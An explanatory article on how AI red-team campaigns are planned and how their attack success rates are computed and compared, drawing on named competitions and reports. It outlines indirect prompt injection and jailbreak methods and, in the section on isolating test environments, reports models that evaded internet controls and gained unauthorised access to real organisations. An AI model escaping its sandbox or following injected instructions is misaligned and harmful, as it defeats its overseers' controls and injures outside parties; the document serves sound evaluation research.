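# Red-team testing campaigns for AI systems: how they are designed and what their statistics assume

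## What is a red-team campaign, and what statistical model lies behind its numbers?

A red-team campaign is a planned, time-limited effort in which human testers try to make an AI system misbehave. One tester might coax a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon. Another might hide an instruction in a web page so that an AI agent (a system that acts for its user, for example by sending email or running code) leaks the user's files when it reads the page. The organisers choose the testers, the target and the rules in advance. Afterwards they report the weaknesses the testers found and, often, the share of attempts that succeeded.

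According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the term "red team" comes from military war games that set an enemy "red team" against a home "blue team". Computer security adopted it for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a network, and AI developers took it from there. Its meaning has since loosened. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover almost any serious test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises and found that they differed in their goals, testers, resources and what the organisers disclosed. "Campaign" is a narrower term, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues,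 2024) uses for an effort limited to one model or system, or to one issue of concern.

Campaigns vary widely in size. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people spent up to 45 minutes each attacking a language model and made 82 attempts in total. An attempt is one try at making the system misbehave, and each of these took between 1 and 26 turns. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a much larger public competition, in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models and produced 8,648 successful attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by number of testers, by expertise (specialists, crowdworkers, the general public) and by whether people worked alone or in teams. Teamwork matters a good deal for the statistics because teammates tell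 each other what works.

### How a campaign differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed list of test items that evaluators put to every model, so a developer can compare two models on it and other people can repeat the run. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft's AI red team, insist that red teaming is a different activity. Human testers can find kinds of harm that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark, though this takes much more labour. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST, adds that real attackers keep tailoring their techniques to the target and its defences, which a fixed list cannot do. Red teaming can also supply material for benchmarks, as when the organisers of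 the public challenge in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) used participants' attacks in open benchmarks.

In an automated attack run, a program writes or varies the prompts, sends them and often scores the replies as well. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attacks on the same challenges. The automated attacks succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those suited to systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that needed a new idea. Many organisers combine the two, for instance by having a model generate many variations of prompts that people wrote. For the statistics, the important difference is that a program can start every try from the same state, whereas a human tester remembers earlier tries. *HAVE* (2026), a system for checking whether software exploits work, restores a virtual machine to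 a saved snapshot before each trial so that no trial affects the next.

A bug bounty offers payment for reports of weaknesses. An open-ended bounty has no closing date or chosen group of testers, and participants normally report only the attempts that worked. The organiser cannot calculate a success rate from these reports because they don't show how many attempts were made. However, some programmes called bug bounties have tighter limits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a recurring competition run by Gray Swan, a company that hosts public red-teaming contests, alongside a "bug bounty" that lasts three weeks and covers one type of attack on AI agents. A bounty with those limits is effectively a red-team campaign if someone also logs the failed attempts.

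### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

Organisers run campaigns to find failures and to measure how often failures occur, and they frequently hope to do both at once.

A red team looking for new risks needs only one example to show that a risk exists. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o heard its speech feature imitate the user's own voice. The company didn't need to know how often this happened to know that it had a new risk to deal with. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". CSET points out that testers can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. AI systems also choose their words partly at random, so a team with a prompt that worked once may not know how likely it is to work again. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this among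 the difficulties of their own operations.

Measuring is harder to define, because a percentage is useful only as an estimate of something beyond the attempts that people happened to make. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the observed rate as an estimate of a population quantity, which one can define only after stating what attackers want, how often they want each thing, what they have to work with and what counts as success. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its guidance on statistical models, similarly distinguishes performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A human campaign usually has no such list of questions, and its universe is whatever attacks testers of this kind would think of under the campaign's rules. For that reason, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm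 rate is a property of the model together with the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method, rather than of the model alone.

A campaign designed to find failures can give a poor estimate of how often they occur. Testers looking for failures should spend more time on the areas where they find them. Feffer and colleagues describe an early exercise in which some testers, under time pressure, kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. The examples collected this way may still be useful, but the overall failure rate is close to meaningless because it depends on how the testers divided their time.

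Designing a campaign to measure something can also make it worse at finding new weaknesses. To estimate how often an image generator showed gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. That yields a frequency, but a tester who must send the same words 50 times cannot follow a hunch. Rules about sharing create the same conflict. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which had people attack versions of the model GPT-5-Mini, designed its prizes to discourage testers from sharing their work, because sharing leads to overestimates of what each individual can do. That is sensible for measurement, but an organiser who only wanted to find as many weaknesses as possible would presumably want testers to share.

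### An invented campaign

In a hypothetical campaign, a company hires 40 testers to attack an AI assistant. The company names eight categories of harm, assigns five testers to each, and has every tester make 150 attempts.

| Feature of the invented campaign | Figure |
|---|---|
| Harm categories | 8 |
| Testers | 40 (5 per category) |
| Attempts | 6,000 (150 per tester, 750 per category) |
| Successes | 60 |
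| Categories with no success | 1 (0 in 750 attempts) |
| Distinct techniques among the successes | 22 |
| Techniques that succeeded once | 12 |
| Techniques that succeeded twice | 4 |
| Techniques that succeeded three times or more | 6 (40 successes between them) |

A finding is a distinct weakness or technique, so the 60 successes in the invented campaign amount to 22 findings. The campaign's raw success rate is 60 divided by 6,000, or 1%.

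### The binomial model

To treat that 1% as an estimate, one needs a model of how the successes arose. The simplest one likens each attempt to the toss of a biased coin. There are *n* attempts, each either succeeds or fails, each has the same probability *p* of success, and no attempt influences another. The number of successes, *K*, then follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

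p^k is the chance that *k* particular attempts all succeed, and (1 − p)^(n − k) is the chance that all the others fail. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. With 10 attempts and a *p* of 10%, there is a 35% chance of no success, 39% of exactly one, 19% of exactly two and 7% of three or more. Two equally good testers could therefore get zero and three successes by luck alone. The average number of successes under the model is *np*, so the natural estimate of *p* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

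Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same model to show how repeated attempts raise the chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If *p* is 1%, this chance rises from 1% after one attempt to about 60% after 90, although no single attempt has become more effective. Human red teaming typically involves adaptive attacks and requests that differ in difficulty, and they add that the formula need not describe either.

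Even the requirement that an attempt either succeeds or fails can be hard to meet. In the stereotyping exercise, the evaluators classed 52 of the 82 attempts as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

Organisers rarely report these details. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none with enough information to judge whether the trials were independent. NIST recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

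### Independence

Trials are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probabilities of the others. Coin tosses are independent, but guesses at a four-digit code are not, because each wrong guess rules out a possibility and makes the next guess slightly more likely to be right.

A human tester is much more like the person guessing the code. She reads the refusal, works out what triggered it and rewords her request. Kaur therefore concludes that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last, has run only one trial. A second trial would require a different tester who shares no knowledge with the first. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, likewise counts an adaptive attack of several passes as one trial. By this standard, the invented campaign contains at most 40 trials, and it reaches 40 only if its testers never spoke to one another. Most analysts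 instead count each attempt as a trial and correct for the dependence between attempts, which is defensible if they can estimate how strong that dependence is.

Dependence between testers comes from ordinary features of a campaign, such as a shared chat channel, a team briefing or a published list of what has worked so far. It can also arise from the attacks themselves. CAISI reports that certain families of attack in the 464-person competition often worked across different scenarios and models, so one person's discovery could become many successes. The organisers removed duplicates before counting, but they compared digital fingerprints of the text, so their check would miss a copy with one word changed.

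### The same probability throughout

The binomial model also assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt, but testers differ. In the security contest described in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025), about 56% of entrants never solved a challenge, while more than half of the active participants solved at least ten. Prompts differ too. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to a model many times under different settings. The average chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% for most settings, but the chances for individual prompts shifted a great deal as the researchers increased the randomness of the output. An overall rate of 1% could describe a system that fails one time in a hundred whatever the request, or one that fails constantly in a single narrow area.

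A probability that stays the same over time is called stationary. In a red-team campaign, the probability of success changes as testers improve with practice and get tired. After 45-minute sessions, participants in the stereotyping exercise scored effort highest of all the workload measures. The target may change as well. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models through "break-fix cycles", in which red teamers attacked, developers repaired and the red teamers attacked again. Such cycles are a good way to improve a model, but they make *p* awkward to estimate. If 2% of attempts succeed in the first half of a campaign and none succeed in the second half, after a repair, the pooled rate is 1%, which doesn't match the rate in either half.

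### Confidence intervals

Even if all the conditions held, the observed rate would differ from *p* by chance, and a confidence interval shows how large that difference could plausibly be. The interval is a range of values for *p* calculated from the data. If the same campaign were run many times and a 95% interval computed each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true *p*. The 95% describes the method, and any particular interval either contains *p* or doesn't.

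A common version is the Wilson interval, which *Cortex* uses for attempts pooled across test cases. Writing p̂ for the observed rate, its two endpoints are the values of *p* that satisfy

(p̂ − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n

The interval therefore contains every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of what the binomial model predicts. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2%. Assuming each prompt is an independent trial, Kaur uses a related exact method to calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper limit is about nine times the lower.

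The calculation accounts only for chance variation in sampling. A judge who mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones will shift the rate without widening the interval, and so will testers who spend all their time on the easiest category. The width also depends on *n*, so if the 6,000 attempts in the invented campaign carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones, an interval computed with *n* = 6,000 will be much too narrow.

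## How is a campaign planned?

Before anyone tries an attack, organisers have made most of the choices that determine what a success rate means. They choose the testers, the version of the system to be tested and what will earn a reward. Ahmad and colleagues break OpenAI's planning into four steps. The company chooses testers to suit its goals, decides which versions of the model or system they will use, provides interfaces, instructions and guidance on documentation, and then analyses the results and turns some of them into repeatable tests. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events, and describes much the same sequence in most exercises. Neither outline includes a step for deciding what to reward, although rewards can change what testers spend their time on.

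Organisers can carry out these steps by, for example, hiring a vendor, holding a public event or running an online competition. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* describes a packaged service in which the company recruits independent security researchers to test its customers' systems. Several non-profit groups held a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop, according to the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reported in March 2026 on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, an online competition with 464 participants. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads.

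| | HackerOne engagement | DEF CON 2023 event | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 or 30 days of testing, plus about a week each for scoping and reporting | Two and a half days, with 50 minutes per person | Three weeks |
| Testers | Selected from a pool of over 1,000 | 2,244 attendees and sponsored guests | 464 members of the public |
| Target | The customer's own system | Language models from eight developers | 13 models acting as agents |
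| Tasks | Objectives agreed with the customer | 21 challenges | 41 scenarios |
| Reward | Payments by severity, or a fixed sum for a set goal | Points, with a graphics card for each of the top three | A $40,000 prize pool |
| Judging | Agreed criteria, with an adviser to help on subjective reports | A panel of independent judges | A program and a language model |

### The question and the threat model

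A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" CSET treats the threat model as the core of the design because it determines which tests are fair and which outputs count as harmful. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault, and provides rope and lockpicks if it is worried about burglars or personnel files if it is worried about con artists. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to get in and leave the bank with false confidence.

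CSET describes two AI examples. In one, a company's assistant can read and send email, and an attacker hides instructions in a message so that the assistant sends out private data. In the other, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to someone with no legal training, who acts on it. Testing the first requires people who know how to attack such systems. The second involves no attacker, so a success rate from expert attackers would be of little use for estimating how often ordinary people get bad advice. That estimate would require knowing what ordinary people ask. A practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

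The Arena's threat model was precise and rather generous to the attacker. Each scenario gave the agent a harmless job, such as checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and let the tester write part of one item that the agent would read. The tester could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for, including the details the agent would have to enter. A real attacker would usually have to find these things out. However, the scenario ended after the agent's next turn, so the tester's text had only one chance to work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* therefore presents the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. "Upper bound" is a little strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the testers did.

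### Scope

Once they have a threat model, the organisers must list what testers may attack. HackerOne asks its customers to name the models and services in scope, any connected systems or outside AI services, and the techniques that are off limits. This helps prevent accidents, such as a tester taking down a customer database, but the choice of scope also limits what can be concluded from the results. The Arena's organisers left out the filters that many providers place around a model to block suspicious inputs and outputs, and asked providers to switch them off where they normally ran. The results therefore describe how well the models themselves resisted attack, and a product with its filters on might do considerably better.

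Scope also covers the kinds of harm to look for. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, but gave more weight to misleading pictures and biased representation for its image generator, DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists the areas for the o1 models as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), real-world attack planning, natural sciences, and AI research and development.

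OpenAI's internal teams usually make the first selection of what to test because they know what the model can do and have seen earlier test results. Outside testers may then refine or widen it. This is efficient, but a campaign that begins from the developer's expectations can easily miss problems the developer did not expect, unless testers have time to look elsewhere. Singh and colleagues object that public exercises invite people to criticise a system only after a company has built it, a problem that no choice of scope can fix.

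### The testers

A campaign's success rate depends on who takes part, so the choice of participants determines which attackers the result represents. Ahmad and colleagues list professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages among the factors to consider. Some work needs specialists to recognise failures. For example, scientists helped assess how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. A layperson would have had trouble telling a workable protocol from one that only looked plausible. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more capable.

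HackerOne offers to match researchers to the customer's threat model by skill and expertise, and to meet any demographic or geographical requirements. The DEF CON organisers instead wanted a broad range of people. Besides the hackers who queued at the door, they brought in 220 community college students and other guests from 18 states, because they thought people with different lives would notice different faults. That is a good reason to invite them, but it does not make the group a random sample of the public or of attackers. Fifty minutes is also a short time for someone who has never attacked a language model. The Arena was open to anyone and drew people whose experience varied widely. A low success rate in either event could mean that the model was strong or that many participants were beginners.

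Organisers must also choose between their own staff and outsiders. Staff can start early and work on confidential systems. Outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks and reduce conflicts of interest, although the company still picks them and decides what they see. Early access can give outside testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. The work can be unpleasant, since testers must think like abusers and read what the model produces. Distress, like fatigue, can make them less effective as a campaign goes on. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

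### Model version and access

Developers often change a model several times before release and surround it with further safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access.

| What testers receive | What it can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A model before release, without safety measures | New capabilities and the risk before any protection | Harder to use, and unlike the product that users will get |
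| A model before release, with some safety measures | Whether measures within the model, such as refusals, work | Still unlike the released product |
| A model before release, with safety measures in both the model and the surrounding system | Whether some of the wider safeguards work | May lack policy enforcement and the means to detect and respond to misuse |
| The released product | How the whole system performs, including enforcement and connected tools | Users already have access |

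The most realistic results therefore arrive too late to prevent the first harm, while the earliest results may describe a system that users never encounter. If a tester gets dangerous instructions out of an unprotected model, the developer learns that the model can produce them, but not how often the finished product would.

Replaying old attacks against new safeguards doesn't show how often testers would succeed if they faced those safeguards themselves. Suppose that the testers in the invented campaign attacked an unfiltered version and that a filter added later blocks 45 of their 60 successful attacks. The remaining 15 would give a success rate of 0.25%. But testers who had faced the filter from the beginning would have noticed it and changed their approach, so 0.25% is the rate for attacks that weren't designed to beat the filter.

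OpenAI notes that testers may use several versions of a system during one campaign. Each attempt then needs a version label, or the final percentage of successful attempts will mix systems with different weaknesses. HackerOne advises customers to change the system as little as possible during testing, which makes findings easier to reproduce and helps keep the probability of success steady.

The Arena shows how hard it can be to test every model under the same conditions. Some models can "think", meaning that they generate reasoning before they answer. The organisers turned thinking off for fairness, but it stayed on for three models. Three models, including one of those with thinking on, couldn't process images, so they faced only 29 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second half. A difference of a percentage point between two models may therefore partly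 reflect the tasks and settings they had, though this doesn't invalidate the competition.

### Interface and instructions

OpenAI has given testers access through a programming interface (API), the product itself, and special platforms that can show several responses side by side. With an API, a tester can write a script that sends hundreds of variations. The product gives a better idea of what users will experience. A platform with set questions produces tidier data but narrows the testers' tasks. CSET, which reviewed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, adds that the interface determines who can test. People who can't code have to use ready-made tools, whether or not those tools fit the threat model.

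An "attempt" can mean different things under these arrangements. Someone typing into a chat window may spend 20 minutes on one conversation, while a script can make a thousand tries in the same time, most with no chance of success. Organisers who want to compare testers should give them the same equipment. At DEF CON, everyone used one of 156 secured Chromebooks and a shared platform. In the Arena, testers used a web page and could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to request a formal judgement. That made it easy to adjust an attack and try again, as a real attacker would.

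Instructions to testers can be open-ended or specific. Ahmad and colleagues favour open-ended instructions for finding unknown risks, and set domains and threat models for more structured work. Small differences in wording can change what a campaign tests. One DEF CON challenge asked people to reproduce a known prompt injection, which tested whether developers had fixed known vulnerabilities. Another asked for a harmful response without any of the techniques on a handout, to test whether participants could find new vulnerabilities. Instructions can also assign testers to particular areas, which affects the range of attacks a campaign covers.

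Planners must also decide how much to tell testers about the defences. HackerOne recommends that customers share architecture diagrams, model versions, known safeguards and example prompts, so that testers spend less time working out how the system operates. This makes sense for a customer who has paid for 15 days of testing. But testers with this information resemble a well-informed insider more than a stranger, so if the threat model specifies a stranger, their success rate will probably be too high.

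### Isolating the test environment

If the target is an agent that can run code or use the internet, organisers need to make sure it cannot affect anyone outside the test. HackerOne recommends a dedicated sandbox, a copy of the system kept apart from live operations. Two developers disclosed in 2026 that this kind of isolation had failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in its internal cybersecurity evaluations that July got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then described three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. These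 evaluations tested what the models could do, but a campaign in which people attack a capable agent carries a similar risk. The failures were also rare enough to escape notice. Anthropic found its three after reviewing 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest to April, although the review began only on 23 July. A campaign plan should therefore name someone to check the isolation before testing starts and read the logs during testing, particularly when a vendor runs the environment and each side might assume the other is watching.

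### Incentives

Testers who compete for money or points have a reason to pursue the problems they expect to earn them the most for their time. HackerOne suggests minimum payments of $3,000 to $5,000 for a critical weakness and $200 to $500 for a minor one. For unsafe content it recommends a "flag", a set goal with a fixed payment, such as $250 for getting an image generator to show blood. If a tester thinks an hour spent on the flag has a 10% chance of earning $250, and an hour spent looking for a critical weakness has a 0.2% chance of earning $5,000, the flag is worth $25 an hour on average and the critical weakness $10. The tester will sensibly pursue the flag, even though the customer cares far more about the critical weakness. To avoid this, the organiser could raise the larger payment, limit how often a flag pays out, or hire some testers by the day.

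A change in rewards can change the success rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose that 30 of the 60 successes in the invented campaign came from one easy category. Testers made 750 attempts there, so its success rate was 4%, against about 0.6% in the other seven categories combined. Now suppose that the company pays for every success and lets testers choose their category, and that they make half of the 6,000 attempts in the easy one. If the rates within each group stayed the same, the easy category would be expected to produce 120 successes and the rest about 17, raising the overall rate from 1% to 2.3%.

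Prizes can distort effort in less obvious ways. A contest that rewarded the shortest working prompt would encourage people to trim a working attack word by word, and the organisers might collect many successful prompts that all exploit the same weakness. If every model were worth the same number of points, competitors would have good reason to find the weakest one and keep attacking it. Rewarding the first person to find each weakness encourages variety and speed, but it also encourages testers to keep their methods secret, whereas a team reward would encourage them to share. HackerOne suggests bonuses for novel attacks and for jailbreaks that work across many requests, which should discourage repetition if someone can judge what is novel.

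The DEF CON event offers some evidence of how people divide their time among challenges. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data, reports 2,350 conversations for the most popular challenge, which was to extract a hidden credit card number. The least popular had 191 and asked participants to show that a model treated a majority and a minority group inconsistently because it had overcorrected for bias. The platform presented the challenges in random order, so list position can't explain the twelvefold difference. The credit card task was easy to understand and had a clear right answer, while the other required a careful comparison of two sets of responses. Participants had only 50 minutes, so many may have preferred the clearer goal. The counts are an imperfect measure of popularity, though, because a difficult puzzle can also take more conversations per person.

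Points seem to have affected which challenges participants chose less than one might expect. KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for eliciting a false claim about a historical political figure or event and 50 for eliciting bias against a particular group. The closest matching challenges in the slides drew 741 and 773 conversations, respectively. Perhaps the extra points only made up for the extra difficulty. Most participants also had little chance of winning one of the three graphics cards, each worth about $4,500, and may have cared more about trying something new.

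At the following year's event, 495 hackers tested an open language model called OLMo, and a panel instead paid those who could demonstrate that its public documentation needed to change (*To Err is AI*, 2024). CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document that sets out what a model should and shouldn't do, so another example of a documented failure had little value. This arrangement favours general claims about a model's behaviour over single striking outputs. But the number of payments depends on how complete the documentation was at the start, so a developer could reduce that number by disclosing more faults in advance.

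### Documentation and review

OpenAI asks testers to record the prompt and response or the whole conversation, the category of harm, a severity rating, and notes on how they arrived at that rating. This is enough for a developer to understand and fix a problem. Calculating a success rate also requires records of failed attempts, which bug bounties usually lack, and the tester, time and model version for each attempt. Automatic logging is the easiest way to collect this information, since people tend not to write up sessions in which they found nothing. Organisers should keep the full record even if they publish only a percentage.

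At DEF CON, participants submitted a conversation for judging when they believed they had completed a challenge. The organisers' slides list 6,384 submissions, 2,702 of them accepted, and an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%. The organisers may have used a different denominator, perhaps excluding submissions not yet judged, but readers can't tell. Even the correct acceptance rate would mainly measure how well participants recognised their own successes. Accepted submissions made up about 15% of all 17,469 conversations.

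After testing, reviewers decide which examples are really failures. OpenAI's reviewers first ask whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, the company may write a new one or change how it wants the model to behave. Testers and developers may disagree, and the developer makes the final decision. Leaving the definition of failure open helps a campaign that looks for new risks, because the most useful example may be one that no existing policy covers. It is a serious problem when a campaign estimates a rate, because reviewers who have already seen the outputs can raise or lower the percentage by changing the criteria, even if they mean well. In that case, reviewers should set the criteria before they see the outputs and report anything unexpected separately.

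Developers can then turn the findings into repeatable tests. OpenAI took prompts that people had written against DALL-E 3, had GPT-4 generate many more like them, and used the enlarged set to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote such requests. When testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI built further tests of whether a model could hide information this way.

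Good documentation also creates a hazard, because attackers can reuse the successful attacks it records. The Arena's organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American government AI institutes. The only attacks they published were 95 against the open model Qwen, none of which had worked on a closed commercial model. Withholding the rest was probably prudent, but it lets outside researchers check only a small part of the results.

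### What the Arena's safeguards protect against

The Arena's organisers expected people to favour some targets over others, so they gave the models false names. This prevented testers from picking a famous model for prestige or avoiding one with a reputation for being difficult. Each participant saw a different set of names, so someone who found a weak model could not simply tell a friend which name to select, although the model's writing style might still reveal which model it was. The page listed the models alphabetically by false name and selected the first one by default. Many people leave default settings unchanged, so a fixed default would have sent extra attempts to one model. Because the names differed for each person, the default model was effectively random.

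These measures appear to have largely equalised the number of attackers, since between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. They did less to equalise the number of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest target, received about 19,600 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest, received about 12,000. This difference is consistent with testers gradually learning which names belonged to easier targets, but two models are too few to establish this.

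The competition's organisers began with a pilot of four scenarios, which they excluded from the final results, and then released the other 37 over two main waves. A pilot lets organisers find broken scenarios and confusing rules before the results count. The $40,000 prize pool was presumably meant to attract capable people and keep them working. Without such a reward, a model might look secure only because nobody had tried very hard to attack it.

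Most scenarios used two judges to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The first, a program, checked whether the agent had actually taken the harmful action, for example by comparing the command it ran with the one the scenario specified. This guards against an agent that only claims to have acted. The second, a language model, scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to exceed 7. One criterion was always whether the message concealed the attack from the user, which excludes attacks that a user would notice at once. The organisers removed the attacker's text from what the language model saw, which should make it harder for an injection to manipulate the judge as well as the agent. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model, so the criteria for success varied between scenarios. The organisers chose the threshold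 of 7 from experience in earlier competitions and did not test it on the new data.

These measures do not address the sponsors' interest in the outcome. Several developers whose models were targets helped design the scenarios, and Anthropic had proposed the competition. Their involvement probably made the scenarios more realistic, and the government institutes also commented on the design and scoring. Still, a developer that helps choose the scenarios could unintentionally favour its own model, and using false names on a web page does not prevent that.

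## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, sessions or goals that a judge marked as successful. A goal is something the attacker wants from the system, such as an answer to one harmful request. The choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. In the invented campaign, 60 of 6,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 1%, but testers succeeded at least once in seven of the eight harm categories, a rate of 88%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second might think almost every attack succeeded.

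### When two rates can be compared

People usually report an attack success rate to compare it with another, such as the rate for a competitor's model or for the same model before a repair. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. In their medical analogy, 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% survive on the standard one. Doctors use these figures to estimate how future patients would fare. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the standard one, the percentages would estimate different things, and recruiting more patients wouldn't make them comparable.

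An attack success rate estimates the probability that attacks from a wider population succeed. The analyst defines this probability by choosing a success criterion, a distribution of goals and the attack conditions, and must also decide how to combine several tries at the same goal into one result. An analyst comparing two models should keep all of these choices the same, so that only the model differs. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement "conceptual coherence". They also require "measurement validity", meaning that each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

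Measuring the same quantity sometimes requires different tests. To measure toxic speech in Canada, for example, evaluators would need one definition of toxic speech but different prompts in English and French. Repeating the same test can also mislead. If a developer has trained a new model on the test questions, the new model's score no longer measures the same thing as the old model's.

Differences in goals make it hard to compare categories of harm. Suppose testers in the invented campaign succeeded in 4% of attempts in one category and 0.6% in the others. The assistant might be weaker in the first category, or the testers might have asked for easier things there. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The difference between the rates would be clearer if the goals came from what people actually ask the system,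 because the rates would then measure how often each kind of harm occurs in ordinary use.

The goals may also fail to represent the harm in question. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of these prompts "succeeded" on the first try without a jailbreak. But one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

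Attack conditions can differ between models even within one competition. OpenAI's o3 was added late to the 2025 AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, a month-long public contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the attack success rate against o3, presumably because participants had already worked out good attacks on other models.

### One response or the best of many

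Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 comparison of two automated attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when someone adds it to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on each request, generated one response with the final string and judged that response. Generation Exploitation changes only the settings that control how the model picks its words. They tried 49 combinations of settings and generated eight responses with each, or 392 responses per request. A scoring program then chose the response most likely to count as a success, and the judge assessed only that one.

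The 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% is based on a single response per request. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 would be 98%. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also score GCG on its best result across 392 of the strings it tried along the way.

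To test how far repetition alone could go, they then sent each of the 160 prompts to a smaller model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times without any jailbreak. They used a high temperature of 2.0, which makes the output more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods also counted the best of about 50 tries. The most successful method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

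The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the gap between them may not mean much. Many of the prompts were also fairly mild, and plain repetition might do worse on clearly dangerous requests. Still, if researchers score a new method on the best of 50 tries, they should at least show that it beats sending the original request 50 times.

The right measure depends on the attacker. Someone who can keep trying and can recognise a useful answer needs only one success, so the best of many tries is a reasonable measure. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email may get only one chance before the agent moves on, so the single-response rate suits that case better. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if all *k* tries succeed. This helps show whether an attack is reliable. If an attack works half the time, there is a 97% chance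 that at least one of five tries succeeds, but only a 3% chance that all five do.

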